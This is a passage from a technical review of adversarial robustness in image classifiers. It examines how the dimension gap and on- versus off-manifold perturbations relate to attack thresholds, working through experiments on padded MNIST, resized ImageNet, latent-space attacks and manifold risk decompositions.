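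Haldar and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one set of runs, they made the initial weights 100 times smaller. In the other, they used weight decay of 0.1, which with a step size of 0.1 shrinks leftover weights by 1% per step, to less than 1% of their initial size after 500 steps. Both changes made the networks slightly more robust, but vulnerability to off-manifold attacks stayed similar.

Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights made off-manifold perturbations considerably longer. The results probably differ because of the data. Their data lay exactly in one subspace, so the network's only off-manifold weights were those left over from initialization. Here the clusters also differ off the manifold, and a network trained to tell them apart uses that difference.

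The test is most informative for long shifts. With shifts of length 1, the linear version has an off-manifold distance of about 72 at D = 20,000, ten times its on-manifold distance. An off-manifold threshold far below 72 in those runs would suggest that something other than the learned shifts caused it.

### Circles, planes and nearest neighbours

The earlier paper *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) varied the gap, which it calls the codimension, without random shifts. It used two synthetic datasets, one of circles and one of planes. Networks trained on the circles steadily lost robustness as the codimension grew, under both a one-step gradient attack and an iterative one.

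A nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust at every attack size and codimension tested. If all the data lie in one flat subspace, the reason is simple. For a training point xᵢ, an off-manifold perturbation changes the squared distance to

‖x + δ_off − xᵢ‖₂² = ‖x − xᵢ‖₂² + ‖δ_off‖₂².

A perturbation perpendicular to the data manifold adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest point stays the nearest however long the perturbation is. A wide dimension gap therefore does not make data hard to classify robustly, at least when the training points cover the manifold densely. Networks are fragile because of how they extend their decision boundaries into the directions that contain no data.

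Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training should remove off-manifold attacks, because the perturbed training inputs fill a region with all D dimensions and so close the dimension gap. In the experiment with planes, however, adversarially trained networks also became easier to attack as the codimension rose. Denser sampling helped, particularly at low codimension, which fits Haldar and colleagues' remark that filling a high-dimensional region takes many more samples.

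*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) tests another remedy on the planes, replacing the usual ℓ2 limit on the training attack with each point's Voronoi cell. At codimension 10, the normalised area under the robustness curve was 0.99, compared with 0.94 for ordinary adversarial training. The cells extend much further from the data than a ball that has to fit between the classes, so the training attack reaches more of the empty space.

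### Grey borders around images

Real images already have a dimension gap of unknown size, but an experimenter can add to it. Haldar and colleagues put a border of grey pixels, P pixels wide, around each MNIST image. The new dimension is

D = (28 + 2P)² = 784 + 112P + 4P².

The paper gives the increase in pixels as 4P² + 2P, which would be 42 for P = 3. The correct increase is 372, and the paper's 34 by 34 example image does have 1,156 pixels. Every image gets the same border, so the distances between images don't change.

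They trained a small convolutional network on each version 30 times, for ten epochs (passes through the training data) each time. They also repeated the experiment but stopped training at a loss of 0.02, so that the networks would be equally well fitted. As P grew, the ℓ2 threshold fell and then levelled off. The ℓ∞ threshold also fell, and Fashion-MNIST images with the same borders gave a similar ℓ∞ result after 30 epochs.

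Haldar and colleagues take the decline as agreement with their theory, but it does not follow from the theorem. The dimension gap enters the off-manifold ℓ2 bound only through gτ², the squared off-manifold length of the shifts. A border that is identical on every image adds nothing to the differences between clusters. The attack in the proof adds the shifts of one class and subtracts those of the other, so the border cancels out when both classes have the same number of clusters. Even if we treat padding as an ordinary increase in D, with τ² = d/D, the formula predicts hardly any change for MNIST because its gap is already wide, so the clearly visible decline must have another cause.

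Padding changes several other things:

- **The network grows.** A border of six pixels doubles the number of inputs to the first fully connected layer, from 1,568 to 3,200. The new weights start at random values, and the border gives training little information with which to change them.
- **Grey pixels can move both ways.** The background of an MNIST digit is black, so an attacker who must produce a legal image can only brighten it. A grey pixel can become darker or brighter by up to 0.5.
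- **A frame appears.** The edge between black background and grey border excites the network's filters in every image, and an attacker can alter that response.

The leftover weights described by Melamed and colleagues fit this experiment better than the shifts do, although their theorem does not cover convolutional networks. Measuring how much of each perturbation falls on the border would test this. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would have 32% of its squared length on the border for P = 3.

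In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added dimensions to CIFAR-10 images by inserting pixels of constant value, then trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on them. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but robustness to iterative white-box attacks fell. A projection that removed the attacks' changes along the added dimensions restored robustness. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had built steep boundaries along those dimensions.

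The attacks must therefore have relied heavily on the inserted pixels. But the restored robustness may be overestimated, since an attacker who expects the projection can apply the whole perturbation to the original pixels. The rise in clean accuracy also shows that constant pixels change what a network learns. Bai and colleagues attribute this rise to broken translational symmetry, in which the network no longer treats all image positions alike. A grey border could have a similar effect, so padding changes more than the dimension gap.

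### Higher resolution

Resizing widens the gap more naturally, since enlarging a photograph adds many pixels but little new content. Haldar and colleagues scaled all the images from two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, to three sizes. The table shows the intrinsic dimension as estimated by the three methods they had used on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Image size | D | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
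|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The estimates hardly change as D grows 25-fold. ResNet-18 networks trained for 20 epochs reached about 99% accuracy at every image size. The networks for larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ PGD with perturbations of up to 16/255.

The networks for larger images were more vulnerable to attacks measured by the change per pixel (ℓ∞), but not necessarily to attacks measured by ℓ2 length. A fixed ℓ∞ size permits five times the ℓ2 length at 320 pixels that it does at 64. This extra length doesn't explain the effect by itself, because a network for large images could keep the same ℓ∞ threshold by averaging blocks of pixels, as in the earlier pixel-copying example, and the trained networks did worse than that. The same strategy would make the ℓ2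 threshold five times as long, so the ℓ2 threshold probably rose with resolution unless the ℓ∞ threshold fell by more than a factor of five.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a much broader version of this experiment. They shrank high-resolution images step by step and attacked many kinds of network at each size, including some designed to be robust. To account for the number of pixels, they measured distortion as the mean squared change per input value, ε²/D, where ε is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and D is the number of input values. The distortion needed for a fixed attack success rate fell consistently as resolution rose. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this extra distortion also shrank as resolution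 rose.

They also found that the fraction of the space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues can become vacuous for such data, which undermines the concentration theorems as an explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for the networks. Their explanation needs no assumption about the data. Suppose that one neuron reads all D pixels. To keep its output at a steady size, programmers usually start its weights with variance 1/D, so a typical weight has size about 1/√D. An ℓ∞ attacker changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction helps, and the D small effects add up to about

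ε · D · (1/√D) = ε√D.

Increasing image width from 64 to 320 pixels multiplies √D by five, which would make the ℓ∞ threshold five times smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √D growth at initialisation for most standard feedforward networks. In their experiments it persisted after both clean and adversarial training, but strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

The same calculation predicts no change for ℓ2 attacks of a fixed length, because the gradient's ℓ2 length is about 1 for every D. So the scale of the initial weights can explain the ℓ∞ results on resized images, but not the falling ℓ2 threshold on padded MNIST.

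The experiments above train a new network for each image size. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports a test on a single network, a vision transformer that takes images of 384 by 384 pixels. The network is used to detect unfamiliar images, so the attacker tries to change a familiarity score rather than a class. The attack was harder when the attacker altered the original 32-by-32 CIFAR image before enlargement than when the attacker altered the enlarged image.

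A perfect ℓ∞ attacker with ordinary interpolation could not have produced the opposite result, because enlarging a perturbed small image gives a perturbed large image whose pixel changes are no bigger. The test does show that the attacker's freedom can affect the threshold even when the network stays the same. A fall in the threshold after resizing may therefore come partly from a change in the network and partly from a larger choice of perturbations.

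### Removing dimensions and slow training

Extra dimensions may make networks fragile, but removing them, for example by training on images projected onto their leading principal components, often improves robustness less than expected. Haldar and colleagues offered a reason in their 2024 paper on inseparability, and published a revised version as Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*.

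The second paper instead uses "on-manifold" for directions in which the data vary a lot and "off-manifold" for directions in which they vary a little. Because the data now vary in the off-manifold directions too, those directions may contain information that the classifier needs.

Removing a low-variance dimension can make a classification problem unsolvable. In one example, the positive class contains the points (3, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the negative class contains (−3, −0.5) and (0, −0.5). The first coordinate has the higher variance, but it is 0 for one point in each class. Deleting the second coordinate would make those two points identical, so every classifier would get one of them wrong.

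Keeping the dimension does not guarantee that the network uses it well. The variance of the first coordinate is 18 times that of the second, so gradient descent learns the second weight roughly 18 times more slowly. The table compares a linear classifier early in training with the maximum-margin classifier it eventually approaches.

| Weights | Distance for the two middle points | Distance for the two outer points |
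|---|---|---|
| Early: (1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Fully converged: (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Early in training, the classifier labels all four points correctly, but a tiny perturbation fools it on the middle two. After further training, fooling it on those two points takes a perturbation ten times as large.

This is hard to detect from the training loss. Suppose that the classes overlap in the high-variance directions for a share ν of the inputs. A classifier that ignores the low-variance directions can only guess on those inputs, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each, so its average loss can be as low as 0.69ν. With an overlap of 2.9%, this is 0.02, the loss at which some of the padding runs stopped. A network could reach that loss without learning anything from the low-variance directions. In the proofs, training is fast down to about this level and then slows by the ratio of the variances.

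The argument is limited because a maximum-margin classifier maximizes only the smallest distance from the points to the decision boundary, and the other distances can shrink. In the four-point example, convergence to this classifier raises robust accuracy at attack size 0.3 from 50% to 100% but lowers the 10% threshold from 3.0 to 0.5. Better accuracy at a benchmark size therefore would not show that the threshold had risen.

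### Longer training and second-order optimisers

In the 2024 version, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for 1,000 epochs. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs. Clean accuracy then stayed near 100% on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising.

It rose faster with K-FAC, a second-order method that estimates the curvature of the loss layer by layer, so it can take longer steps where the loss is flat. The CIFAR-10 experiments used only the first-order optimiser Adam, for 4,000 epochs.

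| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Robust accuracy after long clean training | Earlier figure for clean training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | About 80%, with K-FAC | 3.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | About 40%, with K-FAC | None given |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 60%, with Adam | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially trained network. If it is right, many measured thresholds, including those in the padding experiments, come from networks that stopped training too early. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, did not improve at all. Haldar and colleagues explain this by saying that such networks tend towards equal margins for all inputs instead of the largest possible margin.

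The attack was weak, though. It used a step size of 2/255 and just enough steps to cross the permitted distance, so at 8/255 it took four steps from a single start.

A more serious concern is that long training on clean examples enlarges the logits, which can make the gradient vanish and stall PGD. This happened with the 110-layer network that Croce and Hein re-examined.

Vanishing gradients would also fit the rest of the pattern. Accuracy under attack would keep rising long after the loss had reached zero, because the logits keep growing. A faster optimiser would speed up this rise, and batch normalisation would hold it back, because larger weights in a normalised layer do not enlarge that layer's output. So the results do not show whether the decision boundary moved away from the data or the attack stalled. Dividing the logits by a large constant before the attack would help to determine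 which happened, as would running FAB or the Square Attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that long training had the opposite effect. Training beyond the point of lowest training loss could still raise test accuracy, but it "severely damages the network's robustness". The last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients. They also found that gradients were very different on training and test images, and suggested that away from the training data, a network's gradients may resemble those it had before training. If so, longer training would not reliably move the boundary away from new inputs, even when it moves the boundary away from training inputs.

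## Measurements on real images with an estimated manifold

Haldar and colleagues chose the matrix M in their simulations, so they could confine an attack exactly to the manifold. For real images nobody knows M, so researchers estimate the manifold from the data and confine the attack to the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, some of the off-manifold part of a perturbation is treated as on-manifold, or the reverse.

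### Estimating the manifold

The simplest estimate uses local principal components. An experimenter subtracts an image from each of its nearest neighbours in the dataset and treats the main directions of these differences as the tangent space. The attacker stays in that space by projecting every gradient onto it, as in the simulations. The neighbours have to be close enough that the manifold bends little between them and the image. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line to a neighbour 0.5 away along the curve points 14 degrees off the tangent.

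An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into k numbers, called the latent code, and decodes them into an image as close to the original as possible. The images the decoder can produce form a surface with at most k dimensions. An experimenter can find the surface's tangent directions at one image by changing each latent number slightly, decoding the result and recording how the image changes.

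The attacker can also search among the latent codes directly. With an encoder enc and a decoder dec, the search becomes

maximise L(dec(enc(x) + ζ), y) subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η,

where ζ is a change to the latent code and η its maximum size. Every image the attacker tries then lies on the learned manifold. A common choice is a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder with two extra training goals: its codes should follow a simple Gaussian distribution, and a second network should be unable to tell its images from real ones. The limit η is in latent units, so the decoder determines how far the pixels move.

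Small errors in the estimated tangent directions can cause large errors in the measured on-manifold distance. Suppose a network is six times as sensitive to movement off the manifold as to movement along it. If the estimated tangent tilts by 10 degrees towards the sensitive direction, a step along it has cos 10° + 6 · sin 10° ≈ 2.0 times the effect of a true on-manifold step. The measured on-manifold distance is then about half the true one, although only 3% of the perturbation's squared length lies off the manifold. With too few latent dimensions, some real variation counts as off-manifold, and with too many, some off-manifold variation counts as on-manifold.

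Latent attacks also suffer from reconstruction error, since the decoder rarely returns the original image exactly. If the classifier misclassifies dec(enc(x)), the attack succeeds with ζ = 0. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) calculates the effect for a linear encoder and decoder. In a direction where the data have variance 2, of which 1 is noise, the decoded images have variance 0.5, so the classifier is tested on altered data even before the attack begins. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes adding the difference between two decoded images to the original image. This leaves the original intact and gives the attacker up to 2k dimensions instead of k, but the result need not lie on the manifold.

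### A font dataset with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random, which gives six adjustable numbers for each letter and font. They also used EMNIST (a larger dataset related to MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). For these three datasets they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that the decoder for the digit 5, for example, should produce only 5s.

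Stutz and colleagues first tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and then searched for the closest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and font fixed. On the font images, the closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the whole length of the perturbation. They concluded that the examples leave the manifold "in an almost orthogonal direction". They found the same on EMNIST with a manifold estimated from 50 nearest neighbours.

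However, a random perturbation would give almost the same result. On average, six directions out of 784 hold 0.8% of a random vector's squared length, so 99.6% of its length is distance from the manifold. With 50 directions, the figure is 97%. The measurement shows that adversarial perturbations are mostly off-manifold, but not that they are more off-manifold than random noise.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold. If a well-trained network has almost the same loss everywhere on the manifold near x, the gradient has almost no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves at a nearly right angle. How well this applies depends on how flat the loss is along the manifold.

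In their second experiment, they searched among latent codes, changing each latent number by at most 0.3. They found on-manifold adversarial examples on every dataset, but these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, made sense to a human viewer. An on-manifold adversarial example must still belong to its original class under the true data distribution. A learned decoder can't guarantee this, and on CelebA most of the on-manifold examples did not look very realistic.

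Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, or mistakes on new data of the kind the network was trained for. Training with on-manifold examples raised clean accuracy, most clearly for the fonts and least where the VAE-GAN approximated the data poorly. Ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many font images to match the accuracy of clean training.

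If attacks with a fixed budget already succeed nearly 100% of the time, their success rate can barely rise when robustness falls. But the researchers found the same independence with ℓ2 attacks, which succeeded less often, and with the average perturbation size on CelebA.

On-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors almost by definition, because the data distribution could have produced them. They can remain even when test error is low. In the first version of *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018), PGD stayed on the sphere by rescaling every point to its original length, and it still found nearby errors in a network with almost no test error.

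### Distances along and away from the manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) measured how far an attack has to move an image before the classifier mislabels it, which success rates do not show. They estimated tangent spaces with autoencoders and ran ℓ2 PGD on networks trained on clean images, stopping at the first misclassification. They projected each gradient onto the tangent space, onto its orthogonal complement, or not at all. For CIFAR-10 they used only planes and cars, and for ImageNet only goldfish and white sharks.

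The unrestricted distances in the table follow from the percentages Shamir and colleagues report. The last column gives √(D/k), the ratio for a linear classifier with random weights.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions k of D | Unrestricted distance | On-manifold distance | Off-manifold, relative to unrestricted | On-manifold, relative to unrestricted | Same ratio for random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
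| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 103% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 101% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 102% | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The attacker needs a perturbation 3.6 to 6.2 times as long when denied the off-manifold directions, but one of almost the same length when denied the on-manifold directions. Random weights would give a similar pattern, as in the simulations. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the network is less sensitive to the manifold than it would be with random weights. The CIFAR-10 figure is rough because the on-manifold attack moved in steps of 1.2, almost two thirds of the mean distance it found.

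Shamir and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, where they split ordinary PGD perturbations and compared the length of the whole with the length of the on-manifold part. Squaring the ratios gives on-manifold shares of about 7% for MNIST, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 3% for ImageNet, compared with 2%, 4% and 2% for random directions. On MNIST, ordinary attacks therefore move along the manifold more than random perturbations would. The researchers suggest this is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST.

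They also found that the on-manifold part alone produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the network's scores, and they took this as evidence that networks mainly respond to off-manifold changes. For a linear classifier, however, the share of the effect always equals the share of the squared length. These figures are close to the 7%, 3% and 3% above, so they add little. The off-manifold distances are equally predictable, since the earlier formula for linear classifiers gives 104%, 101% and 102% of the unrestricted ones.

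The estimated manifold is far from exact. The average ℓ2 distance between an image and its decoded copy was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 26 times the distance to the decision boundary. The tangent directions are those at the decoded copy rather than at the image under attack. Shamir and colleagues also report mean squared errors, which would correspond to much smaller distances of about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet, but even these are larger than the perturbations that fool the networks.

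The estimate still captures something meaningful. The on-manifold part of one perturbation opened the loops of an 8, making it look more like a 2. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold part of another turned a plane's surroundings blue, like the sea around a ship. The off-manifold parts looked like noise.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose that the short off-manifold distances arise because training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the whole data manifold and stays close to it, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold lets the network separate neighbouring images with only slight bends in the boundary, but it also means a tiny perpendicular step crosses the boundary.

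They could watch this happen in a two-layer network with data on a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the mean distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance would also fall if the gradients grew steeper in all directions, including along the manifold.

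The model also predicts that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so off-manifold distances should grow while on-manifold distances stay roughly the same. Consistent with this, Fawzi and colleagues found, using a CIFAR-10 generator, that adversarial training greatly reduced the ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted distances.

In the linear version of Haldar and colleagues' shifted-cluster model, the on-manifold distance is 3.5 times the off-manifold distance, as on MNIST, only if the shifts are about four times as long as the signal. Their theorem allows only much shorter shifts. No shift length gives a ratio as high as the one measured on CIFAR-10. The measured ratios are closer to those for random weights, which fits Melamed and colleagues' explanation that training leaves many off-manifold weights unchanged.

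### Attacks within the estimated manifold

Xiao and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Their first experiment compared PGD on the latent codes of a class-conditional generator with ordinary ℓ∞ PGD on pixels.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | 3.9% | 10.7% |
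| MNIST | Adversarial, on pixels | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on latent codes | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on pixels | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on latent codes | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Clean | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, on pixels | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, on latent codes | 0.03% | 27.5% |

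After clean training, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. After adversarial training on pixels, it was much stronger on all three datasets. Training on either kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. Training on both kinds worked well on MNIST, where accuracy was about 96% under each attack, and less well on CIFAR-10, where it was 50% under the pixel attack and 29% under the latent one.

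The success rates depend on budgets that have no common unit. For CIFAR-10, the pixel budget was 8/255 and the latent budget was 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets by looking at the quality of the generated images, and acknowledge that the resulting pixel changes can be large. A smaller latent budget could have reversed the ranking. Part of the latent attack's success may also come from decoding errors. The networks' accuracy on decoded images before any attack would help show how much.

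Their second experiment avoids both problems. They computed the principal components of the training images in each class and restricted an ℓ2 attack to the directions with the most or the least variance. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 12% when the attack was restricted to the 500 highest-variance directions, 22% when it was restricted to the 500 lowest-variance directions, and 5% when it was unrestricted. The two restricted attacks had the same number of directions and the same pixel budget, so comparing them is a fair test of which directions the network is more sensitive to.

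The high-variance directions only loosely approximate the manifold. Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are all far below 500, so most of these directions must point off the curved manifold at any given image. They are probably better described as directions of broad, smooth changes to the image.

The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. With 1,000 directions, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.7% and 66.4%, and they assign the lower one to attacks in the low-variance directions. This contradicts their conclusion, so they may have swapped the labels. Both figures are also below the 73.2% they give for the unrestricted attack, even though a well-run unrestricted attack can't do worse than a restricted one at an equal budget, because it can use all the same perturbations.

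Their theoretical model gives each class a Gaussian distribution. In it, ordinary attacks concentrate on the low-variance directions, and the loss becomes infinite when an input leaves the data's subspace. This does not contradict the experiment, because the model's loss measures how improbable an input is, while the experiment counts wrong answers.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Shamir and colleagues measured how long a perturbation has to be to defeat the classifier, while Xiao and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeds within a budget. A network can have a decision boundary very close to the images in off-manifold directions and still fail on most images when the attacker has a large latent budget. Stutz and colleagues also used a latent budget but found on-manifold adversarial examples hard to obtain, so even two latent attacks can give different results when their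 decoders and budgets differ.

The number of directions explains much of the remaining difference. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues gave the off-manifold attacker 2,944 directions and the on-manifold attacker 128, whereas Xiao and colleagues gave each attacker 500. The larger number of directions is enough to explain the shorter off-manifold distances on MNIST and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, sensitivity is also slightly higher on average for off-manifold directions than for on-manifold ones, even though it is lower for the 500 lowest-variance directions than for the 500 highest-variance ones. These results can both hold if the network is most sensitive to directions of intermediate variance, but this is only a guess because the studies used different networks and different estimates of the manifold.

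The main evidence for an off-manifold cause is that attacks with a small pixel budget become much weaker when confined to the manifold, but stay almost as strong when confined to directions off it. More training data improves on-manifold robustness but hardly affects ordinary robustness, which suggests that the two have different causes. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that, on CIFAR-10, batches of adversarial examples with larger tangential components tended to have lower loss. An attacker can exploit the off-manifold directions whether the classifier is vulnerable along each one or only because there are so many of them.

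Defenders of the on-manifold view can reply that a network may resist small pixel changes and still fail on realistic images. The MNIST network trained on pixel attacks kept 95.5% accuracy under those attacks but only 15.5% under latent ones. With equal numbers of directions and equal pixel budgets, attacks along the high-variance directions were also more effective against a normally trained network. On the concentric spheres, adversarial examples exist on the manifold itself, so leaving the manifold can't be their only cause.

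The first argument is more relevant to attack thresholds, which are the length of the shortest successful change in pixel space. The training results in the table above suggest that on-manifold failures are a separate weakness rather than a milder form of the same one. Neither argument shows that a wide dimension gap causes fragility, because none of the three studies varied the gap.

### Adding the two kinds of risk

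If one attack works along the manifold and another works away from it, it is tempting to add their success rates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, worked out when this is justified. The adversarial risk R(ε) is 1 minus robust accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations up to size ε. The in-manifold risk allows only perturbed inputs on the manifold, and the normal risk allows only perturbations perpendicular to it. For any ε that is small compared with the manifold's bends,

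R(ε) ≤ R_std + R_normal(ε) + R_in(2ε) + N(ε),

where R_std is the ordinary error rate. The last term, N(ε), is the "nearby-normal risk". It counts inputs that are safe from both restricted attacks but have a neighbour on the manifold, within 2ε, that a perpendicular perturbation can defeat.

The proof starts with an input x and a misclassified point x′ within ε of it. If x′ is x itself, x is counted in the ordinary error rate. If x′ lies perpendicular to the manifold at x, x is counted in the normal risk. Otherwise, let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. It is at most ε from x′ and therefore at most 2ε from x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x is counted in the in-manifold risk. If it gets x″ right, x″ is a vulnerable neighbour, because the misclassified point x′ lies perpendicular to the manifold at x″, and x is counted in N(ε).

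Zhang and colleagues show with a counterexample that the last term is necessary. The data all belong to one class and lie on a line segment from 0 to 1 in a plane. The decision boundary is at distance 1 on either side of most of the segment, but at distance ε/2 over n intervals, each 1/n² wide. The classifier is right everywhere on the segment, so the ordinary error and the in-manifold risk are both zero. Only inputs in those n intervals are vulnerable to perpendicular attacks, so the normal risk is n · 1/n² = 1/n.

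For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the normal risk is 1%, but every input is within 0.01 of an interval. An attacker can move any input sideways by up to 0.01 and then up by slightly more than 0.05. The total length of this move is just over 0.05, well within the budget, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

The normal risk here only approaches zero as n grows, although the abstract describes both restricted risks as zero. If it were exactly zero and data occurred everywhere along the manifold, the theorem would give R(ε) ≤ R_std + R_in(2ε), so the adversarial risk would also be zero. A normal risk of 1% does not guarantee this bound.

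The success rates of the two restricted attacks do not add up to that of the unrestricted attack, although the squared lengths of a perturbation's two parts do add up to the squared length of the whole. The sum of the rates can be too high, because both attacks may defeat the same inputs, or too low, because some inputs are defeated only by a perturbation that combines both parts. The single input in the earlier linear example with weights (3, 4) is of the second kind, since at a permitted size of 1.1 both restricted attacks fail and the unrestricted one succeeds. Each restricted attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

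Zhang and colleagues checked the inequality on artificial data in two and three dimensions. It held, but for normally trained classifiers the right-hand side was roughly two to four times the measured risk. In a follow-up, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, they used real images, with an autoencoder to estimate the manifold and an 18-layer network as the classifier. They could not compute N(ε), so they summed the other three terms. The sum exceeded the adversarial risk on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on MNIST.

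The paper offers two explanations for the MNIST result: either N(ε) is large or the restricted attacks were too weak. The second is plausible because the perpendicular attack tried one direction after another, which is an inefficient way to search hundreds of dimensions. Even where the inequality held, it is weak evidence that the split was accurate, since overestimating the restricted risks would also make it hold.

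### Tangent directions from diffusion models

A diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, usually represents the data much better than the small autoencoders in these studies. No attack study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use one to measure the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a perturbation, though two recent papers come close. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate adversarial images, but scores them by success rate and image quality, not by distance from an original. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* describes a projection towards the manifold, but in practice approximates it by resizing images or reducing their colour depth. These operations remove fine detail from any image, so they don't show which part of a perturbation lay off the manifold.

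*Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) finds the tangent directions using the model's score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Near the manifold, the score points back towards the data, so it changes quickly when the image moves off the manifold and slowly when the image moves along it. Suppose the data lie on the first axis of a plane with variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01 in both directions. The score then changes at a rate of about 1 along the axis and 100 across it. In general, the singular vectors of the score's matrix of derivatives are tangent to the manifold where the singular values are small and perpendicular to it where they are large.

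The separation is less clear for real images. Saito and Matsubara use the method to interpolate between images and to keep generated images realistic. In partly noisy images, they find only a "moderate" gap between the small and large singular values. An experimenter would have to choose a cutoff, and the on-manifold share would depend on it.

*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing derivatives. It slightly changes the noise from which the model generated an image, generates a new image from each altered version, and takes the principal components of the differences. The paper also proves a bound on the error in the estimated directions. Two of the bound's terms, one of which reflects the manifold's curvature, shrink as the changes to the noise get smaller. The third depends on how far the generated images stray from the manifold, so smaller changes do not reduce it.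 The method is designed for editing images. Using it in an attack on a photograph would first require finding noise from which the model reproduces that photograph, and any mismatch would be a reconstruction error like those of the autoencoders.

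## Dimension and robustness compared across trained networks

The dimension gap of CIFAR-10 is the same for every network trained on it, so it can't explain why some of these networks keep more than 70% accuracy at 8/255 and others keep none. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study a dimension that does differ between networks. It is the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with high confidence. They argue that attacks succeed because this set extends in nearly every direction, so any image is close to it.

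### Sampling a class region

Salvatore and colleagues call this set a perceptual manifold. "Class region" is a safer name because the set may not be a manifold. For CIFAR-10, the region of class c contains every legal image x with p(c | x) > 0.9, where p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x.

Each sample starts as an image of uniform random noise. Gradient ascent on log p(c | x) then changes the image, with pixel values clipped to the legal range, and stops as soon as p(c | x) passes 0.9. Two methods estimate each region's dimension from up to a million of these samples.

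The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal components:

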